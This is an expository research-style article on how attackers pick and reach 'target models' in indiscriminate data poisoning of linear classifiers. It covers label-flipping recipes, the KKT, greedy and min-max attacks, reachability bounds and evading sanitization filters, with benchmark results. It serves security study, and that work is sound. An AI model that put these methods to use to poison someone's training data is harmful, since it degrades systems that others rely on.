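# Choosing the target model in indiscriminate data poisoning

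## How a poisoning attack aims at a chosen model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker cannot alter the model directly, but can add examples to the training data, chosen to make the model learn the wrong thing. The usual example is a spam filter. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical competitor who floods mailboxes with junk email containing a company's name, until the filter treats the name as a sign of spam and sends the company's real emails to the spam folder.

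Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by goal. A targeted attack produces a wrong answer on one particular input and leaves the model otherwise accurate. A backdoor attack trains the model to misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error rate on ordinary inputs. This is harder than a targeted attack because a small number of points has to change the model's behaviour on much of the data.

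In one family of indiscriminate attacks, the attacker first chooses the parameters of a bad model, the *target model*, and then builds training points that lead the learner to it. Researchers call these attacks *model-targeted*, which is slightly misleading because the goal can still be indiscriminate.

### The learner and the attacker

The standard setting comes from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). A learner has n clean training points, each with a list of features x and a label y that is either +1 or −1. It fits a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ is a vector of weights. Training finds the weights that minimise the average loss over the data plus a penalty on large weights. The loss is usually the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), which makes the classifier a support vector machine (SVM). A point's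 *margin* is y θ·x. The loss is zero when the margin is 1 or more, and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1.

The attacker adds εn points, where ε is the poisoning fraction. Most experiments set ε at 3% or less, assuming that real attackers control only a little of the data. The attacker cannot change or delete the clean points. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) justifies this rule by noting that changing or deleting existing records typically takes administrative access to the system. The rule may not limit the attacker much. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), a logistic regression model on handwritten digits lost 22.97 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker added points and 23.10 when the attacker replaced randomly chosen clean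 points instead. Choosing the points to replace more carefully might lower accuracy further.

The attacker also knows the clean training set, the learner's training procedure and, in the setting of Koh and colleagues, even the test set. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but defended assuming it because it yields a worst-case analysis and because a real attacker could substitute similar data. The assumption is right for studying how badly a learner could suffer, but an attacker with all this knowledge can still choose a poor target. An experiment with a particular attack therefore shows only that at least that much damage is possible. If the target was poor, the true worst case is higher.

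### One optimisation inside another

Write $D_c$ for the clean data, $D_p$ for the poisoned points and $F$ for the set of points that the attacker may use (pixel values between 0 and 1, say, or points that a filter would let through). The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F,\ |D_p| = \varepsilon |D_c|} \ \text{test error}(\hat\theta) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p).$$

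The right-hand part is ordinary training, where $L$ is the regularised training loss. The left-hand part is the attack, which contains the training problem, so this is a two-level (or *bilevel*) problem.

The attack is hard to optimize because the poisoned points affect the test error only through the retrained weights $\hat\theta$, which depend on every point in the data at once. To find the effect of moving one poisoned point slightly, the attacker has to retrain the model or estimate how the trained weights would change. The estimate uses the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which has as many rows as the model has weights. Even then, the attacker learns only which small changes would increase the test error. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, and an attack that improves the poisoned points through a series of small changes can get stuck at a mediocre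 solution.

Koh and colleagues found that their own step-by-step attack, using a graphics processor, took 286 minutes to raise an SVM spam filter's test error to 17%. An attack that started from a target model reached the same error in 27 seconds on two ordinary processor cores.

### Fixing the target first

Suppose the attacker has already settled on a target $\theta^*$. If the loss is convex and differentiable, a set of weights minimises the training loss exactly when the gradient there is zero. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, which only adds a constant, the condition is

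$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta^*; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta^*; \tilde x, \tilde y) \;=\; 0 .$$

The first sum contains nothing that the attacker controls, so the attacker computes it once and treats it as a fixed vector. What remains is to find allowed points whose gradients at $\theta^*$ add up to the opposite vector. Nobody has to retrain anything along the way. The two-level problem has come apart into choosing a target and cancelling a gradient, and each is much easier than the original. (For a neural network the loss is not convex, and a zero gradient no longer guarantees that training will end at the target. The retrained model may be a different one.)

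The gradient half has the longer history. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, drew on machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. An attacker can design data to produce a chosen model, just as a teacher designs examples to convey a lesson. Mei and Zhu's attacker minimises the distance between the learned weights and the target, plus a penalty for every change to the data. They replaced the inner training problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions, then improved the data by gradient steps.

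In Mei and Zhu's work, the attacker's purpose more or less dictates the target model, so there is no need to search for one. One imaginary attacker wants a wine-quality model to make it seem that only alcohol matters. To get the target, Mei and Zhu relabelled 1,600 wines by whether their alcohol content was above average and trained an SVM on the result. Another attacker wants a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", so Mei and Zhu set that feature to zero in all 4,601 emails and trained the target model on those.

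There was little doubt that the attacker could reach the target model, since these attackers may edit the features of every training point. In the spam example, the doctored emails that produced the target are already a successful attack, but they take an effort of 390 on the paper's scale, compared with 232 for the optimised version.

The attacker studied by Koh and colleagues wants to cause errors but can add only a few points to the training data. Many different models make errors, but most of them are out of reach with so few points, so the attacker has to search for a target, which Koh and colleagues call "decoy parameters". They generated dozens of candidates by training on clean data mixed with label-flipped points, ran the attack with each as the target, and kept the one that did the most harm.

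Suya and colleagues later used this recipe in their own attack and explicitly left the search for the best target to future work. That is reasonable, but it means that much of the published evidence tests new ways of reaching a target that was chosen by an older method.

### Attacks that take a target as input

One of four recurring methods is the **KKT attack** of Koh and colleagues, which searches directly for points that bring the gradient sum above as close to zero as possible. They proved that, for SVMs and logistic regression, two distinct points (one per class, each repeated as needed) can achieve anything a larger set can if the allowed region for each class is convex. So the attack only has to place two points and decide how to divide the copies between them.

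**Gradient cancelling**, from Lu and colleagues, minimises the same quantity but moves every poisoned point separately by gradient descent. It works with any differentiable loss, and they ran it on neural networks as well as linear models. In their experiments, the poisoned points start as a random sample of the clean data, and the attack changes their features but not their labels.

The **greedy online attack** of Suya and colleagues adds points one at a time. At each step, it trains a model on the data so far and adds the point on which that model's loss most exceeds the target model's. The attacker does not need to choose the number of points beforehand. For suitably regularised convex losses, the retrained model provably approaches any target that some training set could produce.

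The **min-max attack**, introduced by Steinhardt and colleagues in 2017, originally had no target model. It repeatedly adds the allowed point that the current model fits worst. Koh and colleagues added the condition that each point must also have low loss under a chosen target model, which pulls the learner toward that target. On the Enron spam data, with a poisoning fraction of 3%, a filter that discards badly fitted points limited the original attack to 10.0% test error. With the target, the attack reached 23.7% test error under the most effective of five filters.

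The choice among these methods can make a good target look bad. Suya and colleagues tested the KKT attack and their greedy attack on a logistic regression model that tells dogs from fish. They gave both attacks the same target model, which had 67.3% test accuracy, and allowed each 181 poisoned points. The greedy attack brought accuracy down to 72.5%. The KKT attack left it at 99.5%, because with logistic loss its optimisation problem is no longer convex and becomes very hard to solve.

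### What a target has to satisfy

Lu and colleagues name two requirements for a target model. It should be strong, meaning that it makes many errors on test data, and reachable, meaning that some allowed set of added points can bring its training gradient to zero. These requirements trade off against each other, and a toy example shows why.

Suppose a clean training set has equal numbers of points at four places in the plane. The points at (1, 2) and (1, −2) are labeled +1, and those at (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) are labeled −1, so only the first feature matters. An SVM with no intercept and a negligible regularization penalty learns the weights (1, 0) and classifies every point correctly. The obvious target for an attacker is the model with the sign reversed, (−1, 0), which misclassifies every point.

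| Model | Weights | Error | Average hinge loss on the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | (1, 0) | 0% | 0 |
| Tilted model | (½, ½) | 50% | 0.75 |
| All-zero weights | (0, 0) | makes no prediction | 1 |
| Clean model reversed | (−1, 0) | 100% | 2 |

No model can do more damage than the reversed one, but it also has the highest clean loss of any model whose weights have the same length, and the learner is minimising loss. The all-zero weights have a loss of exactly 1 on every point, clean or poisoned, so their total loss on n clean points and εn poisoned ones is n + εn. The reversed model has a loss of 2n on the clean points alone, even if it fits every poisoned point perfectly. If ε is below 1, the all-zero weights have a lower total loss, so the learner will not stop at the reversed model. The attacker would need at least as many poisoned points as clean ones, wherever they put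 them.

The tilted model does half the damage. Its clean loss is below 1, so this comparison does not rule it out at any poisoning fraction. A finer test is needed to tell whether a given number of points is enough.

The same reasoning applies to real data. With hinge loss, the reversed model's clean loss is at least 1 plus the clean model's average margin, so the attacker needs a poisoning fraction at least as large as that margin. This minimum rises as the clean model separates its classes more confidently.

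However, shrinking the reversed weights to (−0.1, 0) lowers the clean loss to 1.1 while keeping every prediction wrong, and the comparison then gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.1. Lu and colleagues mapped this effect for logistic regression on 200 points in four clusters. Every target on the map has 0% accuracy, but each has its own reachability threshold, the poisoning fraction below which no added data can produce it.

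To use the loophole in the toy example, an attacker with a 10% fraction must place points at (−10, 0) with the label +1, ten times further out on the first feature than any clean point. If the rules confine that feature to the clean range of −1 to 1, the required fraction returns to 100%, however small the weights. Whether a target is reachable therefore depends on which points the attacker may use. Koh and colleagues likewise say of defences that without a limit on how far poisoned points may lie from the clean ones, the attacker can change the model arbitrarily.

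### The benchmarks

Four two-class datasets appear often in this research. The figures below are for an SVM trained on clean data and come from Koh and colleagues. The 3% column gives the number of points an attacker may add at that fraction.

| Dataset | Task | Training points | Test points | Features | Clean test error | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | handwritten 1s against 7s | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 | 0.7% | 390 |
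| Dogfish | photographs of dogs against fish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 54 |
| Enron | spam against ordinary email | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 124 |
| IMDB | positive against negative film reviews | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 750 |

The allowed inputs differ too. MNIST pixels must lie between 0 and 1. The Dogfish features are the outputs of a neural network and may take any value. The features for Enron and IMDB are word counts, so they must be non-negative whole numbers. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues use larger image collections: the full ten-digit MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

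Clean error varies a little between papers, so damage should always be measured against the clean model in the same experiment. Suya and colleagues report clean errors of 1.1% for an SVM on MNIST 1–7 and 1.5% on Dogfish. The 0.4-point discrepancy between papers on MNIST 1–7 matters because the damage there is small. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the KKT, greedy and min-max attacks, along with one that uses no target model, against undefended SVMs at a poisoning fraction of 3%. The largest increase in test error was less than 4 points on MNIST 1–7, about 9 on Dogfish and more than 30 on Enron. On any one dataset, the attacks mostly had similar effects.

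## Targets trained on label-flipped data

Label flipping was used as a poisoning attack before it was used to produce target models. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the attack to Barreno and colleagues (2010), who labelled harmless emails as spam. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues attacked SVMs with both random and deliberately chosen flips. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the chosen flips did harm even when the learner used a robust training method. In 2012, Xiao and colleagues wrote the choice of flips as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the classification loss.

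Choosing which labels to flip is difficult because there are more than $10^{240}$ ways to pick 124 emails from the 4,137 in the Enron training set, and the effect of one flip depends on the others. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) improves the 2011 and 2012 attacks and adds two shortcuts. One treats the labels as continuous numbers and adjusts them by gradient ascent on the test error. The other builds sets of flips whose effects on the test error are correlated. Both assume that the attacker knows the system and its training data perfectly, and that every flip counts equally toward the attacker's limit.

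An attacker who only flips labels must use the features of real examples. This keeps strange-looking inputs out of the poisoned data, but it also excludes unusual points that might move the model further. The restriction matters less when the attacker uses flipped points only to produce a target. The attacker trains a bad model on the flipped points, keeps the model and discards the points. The attacker then uses a separate attack to search for better points that lead to the same model.

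### The recipe

Koh and colleagues wanted targets with high test error and low loss on the clean data. Their procedure, Algorithm 4 in the paper, has five steps:

1. Train the clean model on the clean data.
2. Compute that model's loss on each test point, and use a cut-off to select some of the points.
3. Flip the labels of the selected points.
4. Add r copies of each flipped point to the clean data.
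5. Train a model on the mixture. Its weights are the candidate.

The flipped points come from the test set, which this attacker knows. Each flipped label is a wrong answer the attacker wants the learner to give, so training on these points pushes the candidate model towards errors that will count in the final measurement. It also fits the candidate to that particular test set, so the candidate would probably make somewhat fewer errors on fresh data from the same source. Koh and colleagues report that an attacker without the test data can still build strong indiscriminate attacks, so the method does not depend on knowing the test set.

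The recipe has two settings, the cut-off and r. The cut-off decides which errors the attacker asks for, and r decides how strongly.

### Copies as weights

Adding r copies of a point has the same effect on training as adding the point once and multiplying its loss by r. Write $C(\theta)$ for the total loss on the clean data and $F(\theta)$ for the total loss on the flipped points, counting each point once. The candidate is then

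$$\theta_r = \arg\min_\theta\; C(\theta) + r\,F(\theta).$$

When the label-flipped points have weight r = 0, the target is the clean model. As r grows, the flipped points count for more and the clean points for less, and the target moves toward a badly wrong model that fits the flipped points as well as it can. Since r is a weight, it does not have to be a whole number.

Moving along the path always trades one loss against the other. Take two weights r < s. Each candidate is the best model for its own weight, so

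$$C(\theta_r) + rF(\theta_r) \le C(\theta_s) + rF(\theta_s),$$
$$C(\theta_s) + sF(\theta_s) \le C(\theta_r) + sF(\theta_r).$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves $F(\theta_s) \le F(\theta_r)$. Substituting this into the first line gives $C(\theta_r) \le C(\theta_s)$. A larger r therefore never raises the loss on the flipped points and never lowers the clean loss. The argument also holds with a penalty on large weights, as long as both losses include it.

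No such guarantee holds for the test error. The recipe controls a loss on selected test points, while the attacker cares about the number of mistakes on all test points. A model can reduce its loss on the flipped points by becoming more confident about errors it already makes, which doesn't increase the number of mistakes.

The four-place example from the previous section shows this. Each place now has 250 clean points (1,000 in all), and the attacker's test set has 50 points at each place. The clean model, with weights (1, 0), has the same loss at all four places, so a loss cut-off cannot distinguish between them. The attacker instead picks points by hand, flipping the labels of either the 100 test points at (1, −2) and (−1, 2) or all 200. The last column gives an upper bound on the clean loss, which is derived in the next part.

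| Test points flipped | r | Candidate's weights | Test error | Clean loss | Bound on clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6 | (0, ½) | 50% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 20 | (0, ½) | 50% | 1 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 4 | (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 6 | (−1, 0) | 100% | 2 | 2.4 |

The model does not change until the flipped copies outnumber the clean points at the same places, which takes more than five copies. Then it switches all at once. With real data, the model usually changes more gradually because the points lie at many different distances from the boundary.

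The recipe also misses a useful candidate, the tilted model (½, ½) from the previous section, which makes the same mistakes as (0, ½) but has a clean loss of 0.75 instead of 1. It misses this model because the hinge loss penalizes each flipped point until the point has a margin of 1 on the wrong side, even though the attacker only needs the point to be on the wrong side.

### A limit on the clean loss

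Koh and colleagues give an inequality that explains why the recipe tends to produce targets with a fairly low clean loss. Write $\theta_c$ for the clean model, $\theta^*$ for the candidate, $D_{\text{flip}}$ for the flipped points with all their copies, and $L$ for an average loss. The candidate minimises the loss on the mixture, so the clean model cannot have a lower loss there:

$$|D_c|\,L(\theta^*; D_c) + |D_{\text{flip}}|\,L(\theta^*; D_{\text{flip}}) \;\le\; |D_c|\,L(\theta_c; D_c) + |D_{\text{flip}}|\,L(\theta_c; D_{\text{flip}}).$$

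The second term on the left cannot be negative. Dropping it makes the left side smaller or leaves it the same, so the inequality still holds. Dividing by the number of clean points gives

$$L(\theta^*; D_c) \;\le\; L(\theta_c; D_c) + \frac{|D_{\text{flip}}|}{|D_c|}\,L(\theta_c; D_{\text{flip}}).$$

For example, a candidate might be trained on 1,000 clean points and 30 flipped copies. If the clean model's average loss is 0.10 on the clean points and 2.0 on the flipped copies, the candidate's average clean loss is at most 0.10 + 0.03 × 2.0 = 0.16. It is at least 0.10 because the clean model has the lowest clean loss by definition.

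A low clean loss also limits the damage, because every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1. A model with an average loss of 0.16 therefore misclassifies at most 16% of the clean data. An attacker who wants a target with 25% test error must accept a clean loss of about 0.25 or more, assuming that the target errs about as often on the training data as on the test data. The recipe can produce such a target with more flipped points or more copies, but both raise the bound.

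The bound is loose whenever the dropped term is large, that is, when the candidate still fits the flipped points badly. Keeping the term gives a sharper version:

$$L(\theta^*; D_c) \;\le\; L(\theta_c; D_c) + \frac{|D_{\text{flip}}|}{|D_c|}\,\bigl[L(\theta_c; D_{\text{flip}}) - L(\theta^*; D_{\text{flip}})\bigr].$$

If the 30 copies in the example reduce the loss on the flipped points only from 2.0 to 1.5, the limit is 0.115 instead of 0.16. This is usual when r is small. With four copies in the table above, the candidate is still the clean model and its clean loss is 0, but the simple bound allows up to 0.8.

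The bound is also loose for large r. It grows in proportion to the number of copies, but the candidate stops changing once it fits the flipped points. In the table, going from 6 copies to 20 raises the bound from 1.2 to 4.0 without changing the model.

The bound shows which labels can be flipped with little increase in a candidate's clean loss. Its last factor is the clean model's loss on the flipped points, so these are the points that the clean model was already unsure about or got wrong. The bound is not needed to find the clean loss itself, since a single pass over the clean data gives the exact figure.

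### Which points the cut-off selects

Step 2 is ambiguous in the paper. The algorithm applies the cut-off to a test point's loss with its original label, while the description of the experiments uses the loss with the flipped label. For a linear classifier, these losses change in opposite directions as the point's margin m increases. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m) with the original label and max(0, 1 + m) with the flipped one.

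For example, the clean model might misclassify one test email with a margin of −0.5 and correctly classify a second with a margin of 2.

| Test email | Loss with original label | Loss with flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| Margin −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin 2 (confidently right) | 0 | 3 |

A rule that keeps every point with a loss above 1 selects only the first email if it computes the loss with the original label, and only the second if it uses the flipped label. The two descriptions can agree only if one keeps the points with high loss and the other keeps those with low loss.

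The choice affects the kind of target produced. Flipping the first email's label makes it match the answer the clean model already gives. Training on many such points preserves existing mistakes and pulls the boundary through nearby uncertain cases, with little increase in clean loss. Flipping the second email's label trains the target to make a new mistake on a point far from the boundary, which could add more errors but would increase clean loss much more. In the earlier example, the bound would be 0.115 if all 30 copies had a flipped loss of 0.5, and 0.19 if they all had a flipped loss of 3.

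Selecting points with a high loss on the original label therefore fits better with the aim of keeping the clean loss low. However, a strict cut-off can select mostly points that are no use to the attacker because the model already gets them wrong. The clean SVM misclassifies 2.9% of the Enron test set, so if the cut-off keeps the 5% of test emails with the highest original loss, more than half of them are already misclassified.

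The original hinge loss also produces ties. It is exactly zero for every point with a margin of 1 or more, so it cannot rank those points once the selection extends to them. The flipped loss can still rank them because it keeps growing with the margin. On a dataset where the clean model separates most points comfortably, the two rules could produce quite different candidates even after reversing the direction of one of them.

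Anyone repeating the experiment should check which rule their code applies, and preferably run both, because two people who say they used this recipe may have tested different sets of targets.

### Every candidate comes with an attack

The flipped copies that the attacker used to train the candidate are a set of added points that can produce it. If a learner with a convex loss and no filter receives the clean data plus those copies, it solves the same training problem and arrives at the same model. The candidate's reachability threshold τ is therefore at most the number of flipped copies divided by the number of clean points.

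This guarantee often requires more points than the attacker can add. Flipping a tenth of the Enron test set and using five copies of each email gives about 520 added points, or 12.6% of the training set. At a poisoning fraction of 3%, the attacker can add only 124, so the KKT attack would have to have the same effect with less than a quarter as many points.

An attack can sometimes reach the target with fewer points than the label-flipped data used to train it. With the hinge loss, a point whose margin is below 1 contributes a gradient as large as the length of its feature vector, so an artificial email with high word counts may contribute a gradient several times larger than a typical real one. The attack can also choose points whose gradients add up in the required direction, whereas those of real emails partly cancel out. The number of points saved depends on the target and on which inputs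 are allowed.

Knowing that a target is reachable also helps in checking an attack. Suppose a model-targeted attack may add as many points as the recipe used, and the flipped points are themselves allowed. If it still gets nowhere near the target, the attack has failed, because adding those flipped points would have reached it.

### Sweeping and pruning

There is no way to know in advance which cut-off and r will give the best target, so Koh and colleagues tried a grid of both. They set the cut-offs as quantiles of the loss, so each cut-off corresponds to a share of the test points. On Enron, the grid produced 99 candidate targets.

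They then discarded every candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than some other candidate. For instance, a target with 18% error and a training loss of 0.35 is worse on both measures than one with 20% error and a loss of 0.30, so it is discarded. A target with 25% error and a loss of 0.45 is kept, because it does more damage and might still be achievable. This left 48 candidates for Enron. They used 18 for IMDB.

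Pruning saves effort because the attacker has to run a whole attack for each remaining target. But nearly half of the Enron candidates remained, and the pruning rule cannot rank them, because any target that beats another on one measure does worse on the other. Koh and colleagues chose among them by trying the attack with each.

Pruning could also discard the best target, because training loss is an imperfect proxy for the number of poisoned points a target requires. Two targets with nearly the same training loss may need the poisoned points to pull the model in different directions, and the points the attacker is allowed to use may be much more effective in one direction than in the other. An attacker with spare computing time could check for this by running the attack on a few of the discarded candidates.

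The smaller number of candidate targets on IMDB is a reason for more caution. IMDB has about 17 times as many features as Enron, so its range of possible bad models is far larger, and 18 candidates cover less of it. A stronger target may well exist between or beyond them.

### What the targets achieved

The figures below are for the KKT attack at a poisoning fraction of 3% and for the influence attack, the slower step-by-step method that Koh and colleagues ran without a target. They tested each attack against five filters that remove suspicious points before training. Each figure is the test error under the filter that best protected the learner. Damage is how much higher the retrained model's test error is than the clean model's.

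| Dataset | Attack | Clean test error | Test error after the attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | KKT, with a target | 2.9% | 22.5% | 19.6 points |
| Enron | Influence, no target | 2.9% | 18.3% | 15.4 points |
| IMDB | KKT, with a target | 11.9% | 27.8% | 15.9 points |

On Enron, the attack that used a target model raised test error by 4.2 percentage points more than an attack that optimised the test loss directly, or about 43 more mistakes on the 1,035 test emails. The target came from mislabelled test emails and a grid search, so this is strong evidence that a crude method can produce useful targets.

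Having a target may not account for the whole difference. The KKT result is the best of 48 candidates, so some of the gain may come from having many attempts. The two attacks also search in different ways, and Koh and colleagues note that the influence attack sometimes gets stuck. Measuring the target's effect would require changing the target while keeping the attack fixed.

The influence attack takes too much computation to use on large datasets, which limits what IMDB can add to this comparison, but the IMDB result shows that the recipe still works on a much larger problem. The highest test errors Koh and colleagues reported for any of their attacks, 24% on Enron and 29% on IMDB, are only slightly above the KKT figures.

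### What the recipe leaves out

None of the five steps uses the poisoning fraction. An attacker who can add 20 emails to the Enron training set therefore gets the same candidates as one who can add 124, although the first probably needs a milder target. A candidate that seems excellent may have a reachability threshold above 3%, which makes it useless to both. Running the attack on every candidate partly solves this, because unreachable candidates tend to give poor results and are eliminated, but it doesn't help if the grid contains no suitable target.

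The recipe also does not adapt to the inputs that the attacker may use. Its flipped points are ordinary test examples, whether the poisoned points must be images with pixel values between 0 and 1 or can be any list of numbers. An attacker with more freedom could reach more extreme models, but the recipe does not search for them.

Koh and colleagues themselves point out a third drawback, that the recipe ignores defences. A target may be reachable on an unprotected learner but not once a filter removes the points that lead there. Flipping only points that would pass the filter may not fix this. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes a backdoor attacker who follows a similar rule, flipping 1,500 labels and keeping the detector's suspicion score for each one below a set limit. The flipped points in that attack are the poison, whereas here the attacker discards them before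 the learner sees anything, and the filter acts on the new points that the KKT attack builds. Screening the flipped points would show that one way of reaching the target gets past the filter, but that way may need several times more points than the attacker has.

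## Targets with high test error and low loss on the clean data

The label-flipping recipe minimises a loss on selected points, but the attacker wants a model that makes many test errors while still fitting the clean data fairly well. Written directly, the search for a target is

$$\max_\theta \; E(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta; D_c) \le L(\theta_c; D_c) + b,$$

where $E$ is the test error, $b$ is the extra clean loss that the attacker will accept, and the other symbols are as before. Solving the problem for several values of $b$ would give a range of targets from mild to severe.

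The poisoning fraction sets an upper limit on $b$. Suppose that a learner trains on the clean data plus εn poisoned points and ends up exactly at θ. The clean model cannot have a lower loss on that mixture. Dropping the target's loss on the poisoned points, as in the earlier inequality for label-flipped data, leaves

$$L(\theta; D_c) \le L(\theta_c; D_c) + \varepsilon M,$$

where $M$ is the largest loss that the clean model has on any point the attacker may add (leaving out the penalty on large weights). A target with more clean loss than this is out of reach. In their 2023 work, Suya and colleagues used the same step to limit the damage of every possible attack. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate on the clean data cannot exceed the right-hand side either. If the clean loss is 0.05, M is 6 and ε is 3%, no attack can produce a model that misclassifies more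 than 23% of the clean data.

### Why attackers use heuristics

Test error is hard to optimise because a small change to the weights usually changes no predictions, so the gradient of the error is zero almost everywhere. Without the cap on clean-data loss, the attacker could often just reverse the clean model, but the cap allows only some errors, and the attacker has to find a set of them that a single linear boundary can produce. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest or most errors is NP-hard in general.

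Koh and colleagues avoid the jumps in their attacks by maximising the hinge loss on the test data instead of the error. That substitution doesn't help in the search for a target. The test data and the clean training data come from the same source, so a model has about the same average loss on both, and the attacker would be maximising nearly the same quantity that the cap holds down. In the four-place example from the earlier sections, two models with the same loss can have very different error rates:

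| Model | Weights | Test error | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, shrunk | (¼, 0) | 0% | 0.75 |
| Tilted model | (½, ½) | 50% | 0.75 |
| Slightly tilted model | (0.5, 0.26) | 50% | 0.51 |
| Label-flipping candidate | (0, ½) | 50% | 1 |

The slightly tilted model is close to the best answer. It fits half of the data perfectly, and its errors on the other half have margins of only −0.02, so each has a hinge loss of 1.02. The minimum for a misclassified point is 1, so any model with 50% error has a clean loss above 0.5, and any model with 100% error has a clean loss above 1.

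A common way to handle a cap on clean loss is to move it into the objective and maximise $E(\theta) - \mu L(\theta; D_c)$, where μ is the weight on clean loss. This is simpler but can miss useful targets. In the example, 50% error requires a loss of about 0.5 and 100% error requires about 1, so a small μ favours the worst model and a large μ favours the clean one. No value of μ selects the slightly tilted model, although it solves the capped problem for any cap between 0.51 and 1.

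Label flipping is a convex approximation to this weighted problem. A test point's flipped loss, max(0, 1 + m) for a margin of m, is at least 1 whenever the model classifies the point correctly, so the total flipped loss is at least the number of correctly classified points. Reducing this total tends to reduce accuracy, and standard software can find the minimum. However, a confidently correct point has a very large flipped loss, which can dominate the training even though the point represents only one possible error. The attacker therefore flips only some of the points and uses heuristics to choose them.

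An attacker could also replace each jump in the test error with a smooth curve and follow the gradient of the smoothed error from many starting points. Each step would take little compute because the attacker would change the weights directly, without retraining, but the search could still get stuck at a mediocre target.

### What a lower clean loss buys

The case for low clean loss is stronger than the upper limit on $b$ alone. Suya and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the greedy online attack, proved a theorem that connects a target's clean loss to how closely their attack approaches it. Write $C$ for the total loss on the clean data, as before, and $\theta_T$ for the retrained model. After at most T poisoned points,

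$$\max_{(x,y)} \bigl[\ell(\theta_T; x, y) - \ell(\theta^*; x, y)\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(T) + C(\theta^*) - C(\theta_c)}{\gamma\, T}.$$

The left side is the remaining distance to the target, measured as the largest amount by which the retrained model's loss exceeds the target's on any valid input. On the right, α(T) is the regret, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that accounts for the penalty on large weights.

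The proof treats the attack as a game played in rounds. In each round the learner commits to the model trained on the data so far, and the attacker adds the point on which that model's loss most exceeds the target's. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The target's total loss is at least as high as that best model's, so the learner's total loss exceeds the target's by at most α(T).

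The clean data count as the first round, where the learner's loss is lower than the target's by $C(\theta^*) - C(\theta_c)$ because the clean model fits them better. In every later round, the learner's loss is higher than the target's by that round's distance to the target. The distances over T rounds therefore add up to at most the regret plus the first-round difference, and at least one of them is no larger than the average. The factor γ then corrects for the penalty.

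For a suitably regularised loss, regret grows only as fast as log T, so the distance shrinks towards zero as the attacker adds points. A target with a lower clean loss has a smaller initial gap in loss to overcome, so the attacker needs fewer points. If the attacker wants a distance of 0.1 and γ is close to 1, reducing the target's total clean loss by 100 lowers the number of points that guarantees success by roughly 1,000, ignoring the change in regret.

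The proof guarantees that some round comes this close, but not necessarily the last one. Its bound also includes a term that the main statement omits, n times the difference between the target's penalty and the clean model's. Two targets with the same clean loss therefore have different guarantees if one has larger weights. For an SVM with unrestricted features, the constant γ is at least 1 − λ‖θ*‖², where λ is the strength of the penalty, so larger weights can also weaken the guarantee through γ. An attacker comparing targets should therefore use the full training objective, including the penalty.

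The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the distance. It shows that a target with low clean loss is fairly easy for this attack, but one with high clean loss may be easy too.

### Choosing new points as the model changes

Suya and colleagues also changed the label-flipping recipe to find targets with lower clean loss. The original recipe computes every point's loss under the clean model and keeps using those losses throughout the grid search. The new version updates the model that supplies the losses. Its steps are roughly these:

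1. Begin with the clean model as the current model.
2. Pick a cut-off and a number of copies, find the points on which the current model has a high loss, and flip their labels.
3. Add the copies to the clean data and train a candidate.
4. Make the candidate the current model and return to step 2 with another cut-off or number of copies.
5. Among the candidates with the desired test error, choose the one with the lowest clean loss.

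The appendix describes the update in one sentence, without pseudocode. It doesn't specify whether every candidate replaces the current model or whether points flipped earlier stay in the data. It also describes the original recipe as flipping training points, but Koh and colleagues' algorithm flips test points. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to settle these details first.

Suya and colleagues report the lower clean loss as an empirical finding and do not explain it. One reason may be that the inequality for label-flipped data favours flipping points that the starting model already gets wrong. An accurate clean model makes few mistakes, so an attacker who wants 15% error soon runs out of such points. An intermediate model already makes many of the desired mistakes, so the attacker has more points to flip. This does not prove that the new version does better overall, because the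 inequality limits the increase at each step separately, and these small increases could add up.

### Old and new targets compared

Suya and colleagues tested both versions on an SVM for MNIST 1–7. They aimed for targets with 5%, 10% and 15% test error, then ran the greedy attack until the retrained model was within a distance of 0.1 of the target.

| Intended error | Recipe | Target's test error | Total clean loss | Poisoned points | Poisoning fraction |
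|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Original | 6.0% | 2,254.6 | 2,170 | 16.7% |
| 5% | Adaptive | 5.1% | 1,767.1 | 1,340 | 10.3% |
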